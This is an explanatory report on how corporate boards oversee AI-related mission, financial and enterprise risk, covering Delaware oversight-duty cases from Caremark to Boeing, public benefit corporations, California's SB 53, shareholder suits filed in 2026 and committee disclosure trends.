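# How corporate boards oversee mission, financial and enterprise risk from AI systems

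## What boards and AI governance staff do, and the three kinds of risk

Corporate oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of corporate governance that deals with the risks a company takes on when it builds or uses AI. A board of directors, often around ten people who meet a few times a year, sets limits and supervises, while employees test the AI systems, run the controls and report upward. Most of the rules that divide this work come from company law and stock exchange listing rules, and are older than modern AI.

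### Boards, officers and committees

Shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive officer (CEO). Delaware law matters most in the United States because so many large American companies incorporate there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. Directors normally act by majority vote, so one worried director can ask questions but cannot order action alone. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause.

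Officers are the executives who run the company from day to day. The board sets long-term plans and hires and fires them, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide on the state's website. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) explicitly separates overseeing risk from managing it. Under its *Listed Company Manual*, the CEO and senior management assess and manage the company's exposure to risk. The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts, must discuss the policies that govern how they do it. For AI, a board might require staff to test every customer-facing system before launch and ask for the results each quarter, but it would not normally design the tests.

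A weakness of this arrangement is that directors learn most of what they know from the people they supervise. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, although courts expect them to read those reports critically. Directors' duty of oversight also requires them to set up a system for monitoring risk and to act on its warnings. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for the National Association of Corporate Directors, warns of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight dictate its terms. AI probably makes this problem worse. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst), a report for the consulting firm Deloitte, includes a survey of directors and executives in which 66% of respondents rated their boards as having little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

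A board committee consists of one or more of the company's directors. The board can give a committee nearly all of the board's powers, but not the power to change the bylaws (the company's internal rules). Several committees can share oversight of AI. For example, *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (Henderson, 2026) describes an insurer whose board gave technology risk to one committee, digital investment to another and technology acquisitions to a third.

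An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company that could sway their judgment. The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director automatically fails the NYSE's independence test if they worked for the company in the last three years, or if they received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and some deferred pay. They also fail if they currently work for a supplier or customer whose yearly dealings with the company exceeded the greater of $1 million or 2% of that other firm's revenue.

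The limit on dealings is loose for very large suppliers. A cloud provider with $100 billion in yearly revenue could sell a company almost $2 billion of computing power a year before the rule disqualified its employee as an independent director. Below that figure, the board must judge whether the tie is material. The NYSE also doesn't treat a large shareholding as a bar in itself, since its concern is independence from management. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, notes in its corporate governance principles that codes and laws in most jurisdictions also call for some directors who are independent of controlling shareholders.

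### AI governance staff

AI governance staff are the employees who set a company's AI rules, test its systems, run or check controls and report on AI risk. Few have "AI governance" in their job title. A chief AI officer usually leads AI strategy. A chief risk officer tracks risks across the company, and the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, is responsible for its legal position. At a company that trains frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time), a safety lead runs tests for dangerous capabilities.

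Internal audit is a team that checks whether other departments' controls work. The NYSE requires listed companies to have one, though they may outsource the job to a firm other than the one that audits their accounts. The OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee, which lets them raise problems without going through the CEO. Many companies organize these roles into a "three lines model", in which one group runs controls, a second sets rules and challenges the first, and internal audit checks both.

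Titles vary partly because of habit and internal politics, and partly because the law leaves them open. A Delaware company can use its bylaws or a board resolution to give officers whatever titles and duties it likes. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) sorts companies into four models. Some appoint a chief AI officer, as the bank HSBC did, and some widen an existing executive's job. Others rely on a council drawn from several departments or leave each business unit in charge of its own AI. The drug maker Moderna put AI under an executive who runs both personnel and technology. BSI found little evidence that any model works better than the others. It sells AI certification and training, so it benefits when companies worry about who should oversee AI, but it gains nothing obvious from this finding.

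Below board level, practice is just as mixed. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), based on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, found that half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. It found no clear best practice for where to put them. The survey dates from spring 2024, so the proportions have probably changed since.

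A job title can also mislead outsiders about what its holder does. JD Supra's *The State of AI* summarises a 2026 leadership survey in which about 38.5% of organisations had a chief AI officer or an equivalent, up from 33.1% a year before. BSI notes that companies typically create the post to drive strategy and speed up adoption, so the increase is weak evidence of better risk control, and a person with that assignment is a doubtful choice to argue for delay. In the Deloitte survey, 72% of respondents said their boards talked to the chief information or technology officer about AI, and only 12% named the chief risk officer. These figures suggest that many boards hear about AI mainly from the people who buy and build it.

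### Developers, deployers and kinds of company

A developer is a company that trains AI models. A deployer uses AI systems in its own business, and usually buys them from a developer. A company can be both, for example when its engineers write software with a model it trained.

What a board can do about a problem depends on whether its company develops the AI model or deploys it. A developer's directors can have management change a model, delay it or stop training it. A deployer's directors can have management refuse a product, restrict its use or negotiate the contract, but they don't control the model itself. Most deployers are in this position because, as Sandlin and colleagues point out, third-party products power the most common uses, such as customer support and marketing. They add that ordinary purchasing checks miss much of what can go wrong. An AI product may give different answers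 to the same input, get worse as real-world data drifts away from its training data, or carry biases that a sales demonstration wouldn't reveal.

A board's duties also depend on the company's legal form. An ordinary corporation exists to benefit its shareholders, within the law. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, run their businesses through PBCs.

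When an ordinary company is for sale, its directors must generally seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) need not pursue that value to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected (Law360, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026).

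The balance is hard to enforce. The law presumes that directors have met their duty if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors owe no duty to the public beneficiaries as such. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted developer worth $100 billion, 2% is a $2 billion stake. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

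A nonprofit has no shareholders. The Delaware Code applies its ordinary board rules to nonprofit corporations, with members in place of shareholders, unless the charter provides otherwise. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company, as OpenAI's does.

### Mission risk, financial exposure and enterprise risk

Mission risk is the risk that a company acts against the public purpose it has committed to. A developer that has promised to put safety first takes this risk if it skips tests to beat a rival's launch date.

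Financial exposure is the money a company could lose through AI spending, contracts, liability or lost revenue. For example, a company might sign a five-year contract for computing power that it must pay for whether or not customers arrive.

Enterprise risk covers all the risks to a company's operations, legal standing, reputation and strategy, which the company manages together. If a bank's AI tool turns down qualified borrowers from one ethnic group, the bank may face regulatory action, a lawsuit and a loss of customers at the same time.

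These categories overlap, and enterprise risk can include much of the other two. Separating them still helps because the usual methods suit some risks better than others. Sandlin and colleagues recommend that companies add AI to their existing enterprise risk management and evaluate it in economic terms. That seems sensible for a lawsuit or a wasted software budget, but it suits mission risk poorly because the harm may fall on people outside the company and never appear in its accounts.

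The three kinds of risk can also conflict in a single decision. Suppose a developer has agreed to supply a business customer with a new model by 1 March. In February its safety lead finds that the model helps with hacking more than anyone expected, and asks for six weeks to add safeguards. Delaying the release serves the mission, but the company would lose six weeks of revenue and breach its contract, which would anger the customer and lead to a claim for damages. Releasing on time avoids these losses at first, but the company could face similar ones later if somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's computer systems.

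No formula settles such a case. Directors of an ordinary company could defend the delay as protection against later lawsuits and lost trust. PBC directors could give the same reasons and could also weigh the harm to third parties for its own sake. Much of the conflict, though, comes from the terms of the contract. A clause making delivery conditional on safety tests would have prevented the breach, though not the lost revenue. That is a good reason for safety staff to see large sales contracts before anyone signs them.

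### Risk appetite, risk registers and escalation

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a board has said the company may take. A useful statement is specific enough for staff to apply. It might bar AI systems from rejecting job applicants without human review, or cap any single AI supplier's share of the technology budget at a third. Practice differs on who writes it. The OECD treats setting risk appetite as a matter for the board, while Marks and colleagues suggest that directors ask whether management has defined it properly. These approaches are compatible if management drafts the limits and the board debates and approves them.

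Staff use a risk register to record each known risk, its likelihood and severity, who is responsible for it and what controls exist. The register leaves out any risk that nobody has noticed. In a 2025 survey of public company directors, Sandlin and colleagues found that only 21% of boards had audited where their companies were using AI. Purchasing checks also miss AI features that employees switch on in software the company already owns.

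Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority, under a rule or by judgment. A rule might require staff to report any AI error that exposes customer data to the general counsel within a day, and to the head of the audit committee within three. Staff have to use judgment for problems the rule's author did not foresee. Many companies seem weak at escalation. Schellman's *New Report* (2026), from an audit firm that surveyed businesses, describes companies that can name an owner for AI risk but do not know what happens once the risk becomes an incident.

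### Who usually decides

Boards approve fewer AI decisions than their legal powers might suggest. The OECD lists overseeing major capital spending as a key function of boards, but just over 11% of the boards surveyed by Sandlin and colleagues had approved an annual budget for AI projects. Schellman found that the chief information officer or head of IT decides on AI purchases in 42% of organisations, the chief data or AI officer in 16% and the CEO in 10%.

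The table shows how responsibility for five decisions is typically divided, though a charter, a contract or a regulator can assign any of them differently. In a small company, one person may hold several of the roles. "High-risk use" here means letting AI shape decisions such as hiring, lending or medical care.

| Decision (typical pattern, not a rule) | Usually proposes | Usually challenges | Usually approves | Usually carries out |
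|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget (spending on computing power) | Chief technology officer or head of research | Chief financial officer | Board above a set sum, CEO below it | Technology and finance staff |
| Model release (developers) | Product and research leads | Safety lead and general counsel | CEO or a release committee of executives; directors where the company gives them that power | Engineering staff |
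| High-risk use of AI (mostly deployers) | Head of the business unit | Chief risk officer, legal and privacy staff | Senior executive or AI council, within limits the board has set | Business unit and IT staff |
| Supplier contract | Business unit or IT staff | Purchasing, security and legal staff | Chief information officer or head of IT; board for the largest contracts | Purchasing and IT staff |
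| Incident disclosure | General counsel or head of security | Chief financial officer and outside lawyers | CEO with the general counsel; board or audit committee for serious incidents | Legal and communications staff |

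## Directors' legal duty to monitor AI risk

A board that leaves most AI decisions to executives must still oversee those decisions. In Delaware this duty comes from court judgments, in cases about medical kickbacks, money laundering, ice cream and aircraft. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) found that by mid-May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, so anyone assessing directors' duties on AI has to reason from the older cases.

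### From Caremark to Boeing

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen considered the claims weak when he approved a settlement in 1996, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to the board's attention. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* quotes his threshold for liability, a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at a reporting system.

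The Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a two-part test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, according to Compliance Week, they must have known that they were not doing their job. The case involved AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. According to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*, the bank already had policies against money laundering, and an employee had not followed them. The court ruled for the directors.

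A director's knowledge matters because company charters commonly include a clause that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, which breach the duty of care. Delaware law allows this clause, but it cannot excuse bad faith or a breach of the duty of loyalty. *Stone v. Ritter* placed oversight failures under the duty of loyalty because, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* explains, a director cannot be loyal without believing in good faith that she is acting in the company's interests. A director who monitors AI badly will therefore usually owe no damages, but one who knowingly fails to monitor it could be personally liable.

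Few oversight claims survived a motion to dismiss until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three customers. The company recalled every product, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce. According to the complaint, inspections had found worsening food safety problems for years, yet no record showed the board discussing them. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news.

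Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that its managers had procedures for complying with food safety regulations. The judges let the claim go ahead anyway, because those procedures belonged to management and the board had none of its own. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that Blue Bell sold only ice cream, which made food safety "intrinsically critical" to the company.

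Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to aircraft safety in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly set aside time to discuss it. Managers allegedly reported on safety when they chose to, and the board had no way to receive employees' safety complaints. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board treated it largely as a public relations problem. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, the missing system and the ignored warning. The case then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

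In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. The plaintiffs claimed that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had consciously ignored warnings of endemic sexual harassment (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*). Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that a board learns what it needs to know through its officers, so the duty would mean little if they did not share it. An officer generally answers only for their own area. A chief AI officer, or a safety lead who holds an officer's post, could therefore face an oversight claim over AI. Goodwin (2023) reports that in March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the harassment problem once they learned of it, and an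 imperfect response is not bad faith.

Boeing's directors won their next case before the same judge. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to repair a defect and never put them back, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. By then the board had changed how it supervised safety, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026) lists a new aerospace safety committee among the reforms that followed the crashes. The shareholders' own complaint included 95 pages on routine reports that the directors had received over three years.

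Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. The shareholders had argued that so many reports of manufacturing trouble amounted to a warning. She agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" (quoted in Nelles, Traps and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*). Their firm represents Boeing, but other law firms describe the ruling in much the same way.

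### What shareholders must show before trial

All these rulings came before any trial. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day (Yehonatan Shiman, CLS Blue Sky Blog). It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial. Courts have mostly decided whether a complaint can proceed, and directors tend to settle when it can.

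A claim that directors failed to monitor AI risk belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf brings a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. People injured by an AI system get nothing from the suit and have to bring their own cases.

The board normally decides whether its company sues anyone. A shareholder who wants the company to sue its directors must therefore ask the board to do so, or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. The usual argument is that those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. In effect, the shareholder has to prove much of the case in writing, with specific facts about what the directors knew, before being able to question anyone. The shareholder in an early case with an AI element failed to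 show futility. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor* (2024) reports the dismissal of the suit, which alleged that a telecommunications company's board had failed to stop its parent from centralising customer data to train AI.

Shareholders get the specific facts from the company's own files. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets them inspect certain records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. In 2025 the state legislature limited this right mostly to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Shareholders will now usually be unable to obtain a safety lead's alarmed messages to colleagues, so board papers matter more. If those papers don't mention AI, shareholders can argue, as in Marchand, that the board never discussed it. Directors have a good defence, as Boeing's did in 2026, when the papers record the warning and what they did about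 it.

### A claim over harm from an AI system

Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to decide which treatments to cover. State law, like California's, requires that a doctor or other licensed professional make any decision to deny coverage on medical grounds. The system denies thousands of treatments without a doctor's review, patients get sicker, and the insurer pays a large fine. A shareholder who wants the directors to repay the company would try to show that the risk was central to the business, that the company broke the law, that the board either had no monitoring system or ignored its warnings, and that the directors acted in bad faith.

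Whether a risk is central to the business matters most when shareholders claim that the board had no system to monitor it. No board can have a reporting line for every risk, so judges ask about the ones on which the business depends. Bonadurer's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes how the court treated a drug company's compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules as such a risk. In September 2025 the court declined to dismiss most of the claims against the company's former directors and officers. A shareholder of a company whose only product is an AI model would have little trouble showing that AI risk is central to the business. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* argues that the duty to monitor central risks extends to AI in general.

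AI risk is harder to classify at companies that deploy AI. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, name AI as a material risk. This is of limited help to a shareholder, because a risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and many important risks are not central to the business. The insurer's shareholder would do better to define the central risk without mentioning AI, since deciding claims lawfully is central to health insurance whether a clerk or a model does it. An AI tool that drafts the insurer's advertisements would probably not pose a central risk.

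Whether a risk is central to the company's business seems to matter less when directors or officers ignored a specific warning. The claim against Fairhurst went ahead even though it concerned harassment rather than McDonald's core business. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) describes another sexual misconduct claim, against a company's directors and chief executive, that survived in January 2026.

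Oversight claims require that the company broke a law, which rules out many claims about AI. Shareholders of Citigroup sued its directors over billions of dollars in losses on subprime mortgages, citing public signs that the housing market was failing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in 2009. He held that the directors had misjudged a business risk, and that the duty to monitor does not make them liable for failing to predict the future. Otherwise, judges would decide with hindsight how much risk a bank should have taken. The same reasoning protects a board that spends $10 billion on data centres that go unused, or launches a chatbot so unreliable that customers leave.

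Zurn made the same distinction between business risk and legal duty in 2026. Boeing's shareholders argued that the board had approved production targets that the factories could not meet safely. She answered that Boeing had adjusted or delayed its targets when conditions changed, which pointed to good faith. An AI developer with an aggressive release schedule could make the same defence if it had sometimes postponed a launch. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, directors may make informed judgments about business risk, but they may not choose to disobey "black-and-white" legal obligations, even if doing so would be profitable.

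A shareholder may not need to show that the company broke a law. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarises the ruling as requiring red flags that clearly signal either illegality or impending damage to the company. On that wording, directors who ignored an explicit warning of disaster could be liable even if no statute covered it. This could matter for AI, where the law often lags behind the technology. But a suit on this basis would be weak, because nearly all the cases that have survived involve regulators or unlawful conduct. The insurer's shareholder doesn't need this argument, because the insurer broke a specific rule.

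It is usually easy to tell whether a board had a monitoring system, because almost any sincere effort counts as long as it reaches the board. Mondaq's article on Caremark and AI warns that a patchwork of controls among operating staff is not enough, and that even well-run companies may lack the minimum because they adopted AI so fast. A board that has never asked where its company uses AI is exposed to liability, and most boards in the 2025 survey by Sandlin and colleagues had not audited this. The insurer's directors may still be safe if some committee regularly hears about compliance in claims handling.

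Zurn called most of the warnings at Boeing "yellow flags", meaning operational problems that managers were already working on or that had too little to do with the door plug. A quarterly report that the insurer's AI system makes mistakes in 3% of cases would be a yellow flag. A memo in which the compliance department told the board that no doctor reviews the refusals, and that the law requires such a review, would be a red flag. Debevoise adds that the warning must relate closely to the harm that followed. A memo about patient data leaking from the same system would not help a shareholder whose case is about refused treatments.

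Bad faith is the hardest premise to prove because it depends on what the directors were thinking. Judges infer it from what the directors knew and how long they did nothing. Regions, an American bank, received a complaint describing how its overdraft fees were illegal and settled confidentially with the complainant within two weeks. A federal regulator opened an investigation in September 2020, but the bank kept charging the fees until July 2021. It later repaid $141 million in illegal charges and paid a $50 million penalty. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the claim against the directors survived. If the insurer's board read the compliance memo and let the system run for another ten months because the system was saving money, the case would look very similar.

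Directors who failed to understand what they read are much less exposed to liability. The Deloitte survey found that many boards know little about AI, and a director who honestly missed the significance of a technical report has been careless at worst. The law protects this kind of ignorance more than seems desirable. The main safeguard is that a board that makes no effort to inform itself can also be acting in bad faith.

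Judges may be shifting in directors' favour. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the 2026 ruling as stricter on shareholders than other recent ones. But the facts explain much of the difference. The Regions directors allegedly let illegal conduct continue, while Boeing's later board was hearing about its problems and responding to them.

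### Does SB 53 turn safety failures into compliance failures?

For years, a shareholder suing the directors of a frontier developer would have struggled to name a law that an unsafe model violated. Mondaq's article on Caremark and AI points out that rules on audit committees and codes of ethics give directors a baseline, but AI regulation is too fragmented to provide one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they test these models and safeguard them against catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

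SB 53 arguably widens directors' liability because it requires developers by law to follow their own safety frameworks. A framework might promise that, before release, staff will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. Before SB 53, a developer that skipped the test to meet a launch date broke a promise, and its board could call the decision a business judgment. Now skipping the test violates the statute, and directors who know about it and let the launch proceed have allowed a violation of law, as the Regions directors allegedly did. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company makes sure that staff follow it. A board that never receives a report on whether they do would resemble Blue Bell's.

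This argument seems right, but it has limits. The developer writes its own framework, and a promise of only "appropriate" safeguards is hard to violate. The developer can also change the framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law may even encourage vague promises. If a model causes a disaster although the company followed its framework, there is no violation. If there is a violation, the shareholder still has to connect it to the harm and show that the directors knew. SB 53 also doesn't cover deployers such as the insurer, whose directors have to look to the laws of their own industry.

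The fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The company could lose more from the damages, lost contracts and settlements that follow a disaster, and shareholders could ask the directors to repay those losses.

### Oversight suits filed in 2026

Shareholders have mostly sued over how companies build AI, and rarely over what the finished systems do. Four suits concern the material companies use to train AI. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes one in which an Adobe shareholder alleges that the board knowingly let the company train its AI tools on other people's copyrighted work. Perera (2026), in *Microsoft Brass Face Investor Suit Over AI Business Hype*, reported a similar suit in July against Microsoft's leaders that also alleged they had misled shareholders about the company's AI business. Konnath (2026), in *Apple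 Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, reported one against Apple's directors and executives in August.

The Alphabet suit comes closest to the language of the Delaware cases. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports a shareholder's allegation that the board ignored warnings about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints while a "tidal wave of litigation" built up. Earlier lawsuits against the company can serve as red flags because a board can hardly claim not to have heard of them. But a lawsuit is only an accusation, and courts have disagreed on whether training AI on copyrighted work is lawful. Directors who rely on a reasonable legal opinion that it is lawful are not knowingly breaking the law.

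These complaints are also not clearly oversight claims. In an article for CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Robert Rhee treats failures of oversight and knowing violations of law as different forms of bad faith. If a board itself decides to train a model on pirated books, the alleged wrong is that decision rather than a failure to monitor. Shareholders may plead both theories, since a claim of knowing illegality doesn't depend on what monitoring system the board had but does require proof that the directors knew the conduct was illegal.

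A suit against Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, involves a clearer kind of law, export controls. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported in October that a shareholder accused the company's directors and officers of enabling a scheme to send AI technology to Chinese companies in breach of those controls. *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks* (Corso, 2026) reported in December that Oracle's directors face a claim in the Delaware Court of Chancery that they hid the risks of building data centres and overrated the near-term value of the spending. The *Citigroup* decision is an obstacle to any part of that case that amounts to calling the investment unwise. The allegation of concealment is more like the growing number of suits over misleading AI claims.

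All six suits were new complaints when the press reported them, so they show what shareholders and their lawyers think might succeed, but little about what judges will accept. The Microsoft and Oracle suits also include claims about disclosure. None of the six is based on the kind of harm in the insurer example, where an AI system injures the people it makes decisions about.

### Relying on reports, including those an AI system wrote

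Directors who face such a suit will often say that they relied on what staff told them. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from staff or board committees. It also covers reports from outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence. A board can therefore accept the safety lead's account of an AI test without repeating the test. But a director who knows that a report is false, or who has seen evidence that its author is hiding something, is not relying on it in good faith and is not protected.

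A law-firm article on Mondaq argues that section 141(e) does not protect directors who rely on AI output by itself, because the statute presupposes a human with professional judgment who can answer for the work. Directors therefore have to rely on the people who checked the output. The section's wording supports this, since it lists officers, employees, committees and "any other person".

A chatbot might condense 400 pages of test results into two and leave out a failed test. If the chief risk officer reviewed the summary and presented it as her own, the directors can probably rely on her, and she is responsible for the omission. If a director pasted the board papers into a chatbot and read only the answer, section 141(e) would give him little protection. He would also struggle to show that he had informed himself before voting, which courts require before giving directors' business decisions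 the usual deference.

Staff at a developer may use one model to grade another model's answers, so that an officer's report rests on thousands of judgments that no person has read. The directors' protection then depends on whether they reasonably believed that the officer had a sound way of checking those judgments. Boards should ask which findings a person has verified, and how, and record the answers in the minutes.

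### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation owe the same oversight duty as other directors, in addition to their duty to balance shareholders' interests against other interests. The 2% ownership threshold applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so a shareholder with a single share can bring an oversight claim, subject to the usual legal requirements. A stated purpose such as developing AI safely would also help that shareholder argue that safety is central to the business.

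A stock market listing makes the balancing duty much easier to enforce. Anthropic sought a value of $1.4 trillion in its initial public offering and then priced its shares at $83, according to headlines that CLS Blue Sky Blog collected in November 2026. Shareholders in an unlisted PBC of that size need $28 billion of stock to sue to enforce the duty. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, shareholders need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at $83 each. Many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could afford that much.

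Shareholders would still find such a lawsuit difficult to win, and winning might gain them little. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the required balance is not treated, for the purpose of damages, as having acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. The standard charter clause that protects directors from damages for careless decisions therefore covers this failure too. Shareholders could ask a court to order the company to stop a practice, but they could rarely recover damages from the directors.

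Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, whether or not the company is listed. OpenAI is unusual in that its directors must consider only the mission on safety questions.

### Developers outside Delaware

American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, wherever shareholders sue. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and Apple in California, so the 2026 suits against their directors will not resolve questions of Delaware law. Judges in other states often follow Delaware's reasoning on oversight, though they don't have to.

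Texas and Nevada have competed for companies partly by making directors harder to sue. SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is $30 billion, far more than most institutional investors own. Nevada holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A claim like the one in Marchand, that directors had no monitoring system, would be much harder to bring in Nevada.

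## How boards divide AI oversight among committees

In the Delaware cases, courts ask whether news of a central risk reaches the board, but directors may decide which of them should receive it. The whole board can oversee AI, or it can assign oversight to its audit committee or to a committee for risk, technology or safety. The choice matters because each committee reads different briefing papers, and directors rarely notice a risk that isn't in theirs.

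A board sets out each committee's subjects and powers in a charter. Many charters only let a committee review a subject and make recommendations to the full board. If the board wants a committee to be able to block a decision, such as a product launch, it should write that power into the charter.

### What companies disclose, and what they do

American listed companies describe their boards' work in a proxy statement, sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, and list their main risks in a yearly report called the 10-K. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) examined what the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed about AI in these documents. It covered the 80 companies that had filed both by 31 July 2025. In 2025, 48% of them mentioned AI when describing how the board oversees risk, up from 16% in 2024. The share that had made at least one committee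 responsible for AI rose from 11% to 40%.

The audit committee was the most common single choice, with 44% of the assignments, and no other type of committee had more than 15%. But 21% of companies named the audit committee while 25% named some other committee, so the accounting firm's table doesn't clearly support its summary's claim that companies usually chose the audit committee. (The two percentages add up to more than 40% because about five companies named both.)

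The trend extends beyond the largest companies. The number of S&P 500 companies that disclosed a committee with responsibility for AI more than tripled in 2025, according to another EY review reported by Corporate Compliance Insights (2025). The evidence for 2026 is less precise. Latham & Watkins wrote in February that "nearly half" of Fortune 100 boards had delegated AI to a committee, but did not explain how it got that figure. *Proxies in Uncharted Waters* (2026), a preview of the year's shareholder meetings, described companies as expanding their disclosures about board oversight of AI. The share of Fortune 100 boards that delegate AI to a committee is probably above 40% by now.

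Companies are much more likely to warn investors about AI risk than to say which directors oversee it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) found that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. In EY's sample the figure was 89%, more than double the share with a committee responsible for AI. A warning in the 10-K takes little effort and helps protect the company if shareholders later sue, but if the company names a committee, those shareholders know which minutes to request.

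All these figures measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what their boards do. EY cautioned in its 2024 review of cybersecurity disclosures that a company may do something without disclosing it. Since late 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe how they manage and oversee cybersecurity risk. The share of Fortune 100 companies that disclosed using an outside cybersecurity adviser rose from 43% in 2023 to 99% in 2025. More than half of these companies are unlikely to have hired their first adviser in those two years, so most of the new disclosures probably described something the companies already did. Part of the rise in AI oversight may have the same explanation.

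Disclosure can also make oversight look better than it is, because a company can name a committee that spends little time on AI. Only 16% of the companies in EY's review disclosed anything about how management reports to directors on AI, and 9% indicated how often. For cybersecurity, the figures were 100% and 99%. An investor who reads that an audit committee oversees AI therefore usually can't tell whether the committee receives regular reports on it. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance*, which used data through 2025, concluded that companies were at an early stage of putting AI governance into practice.

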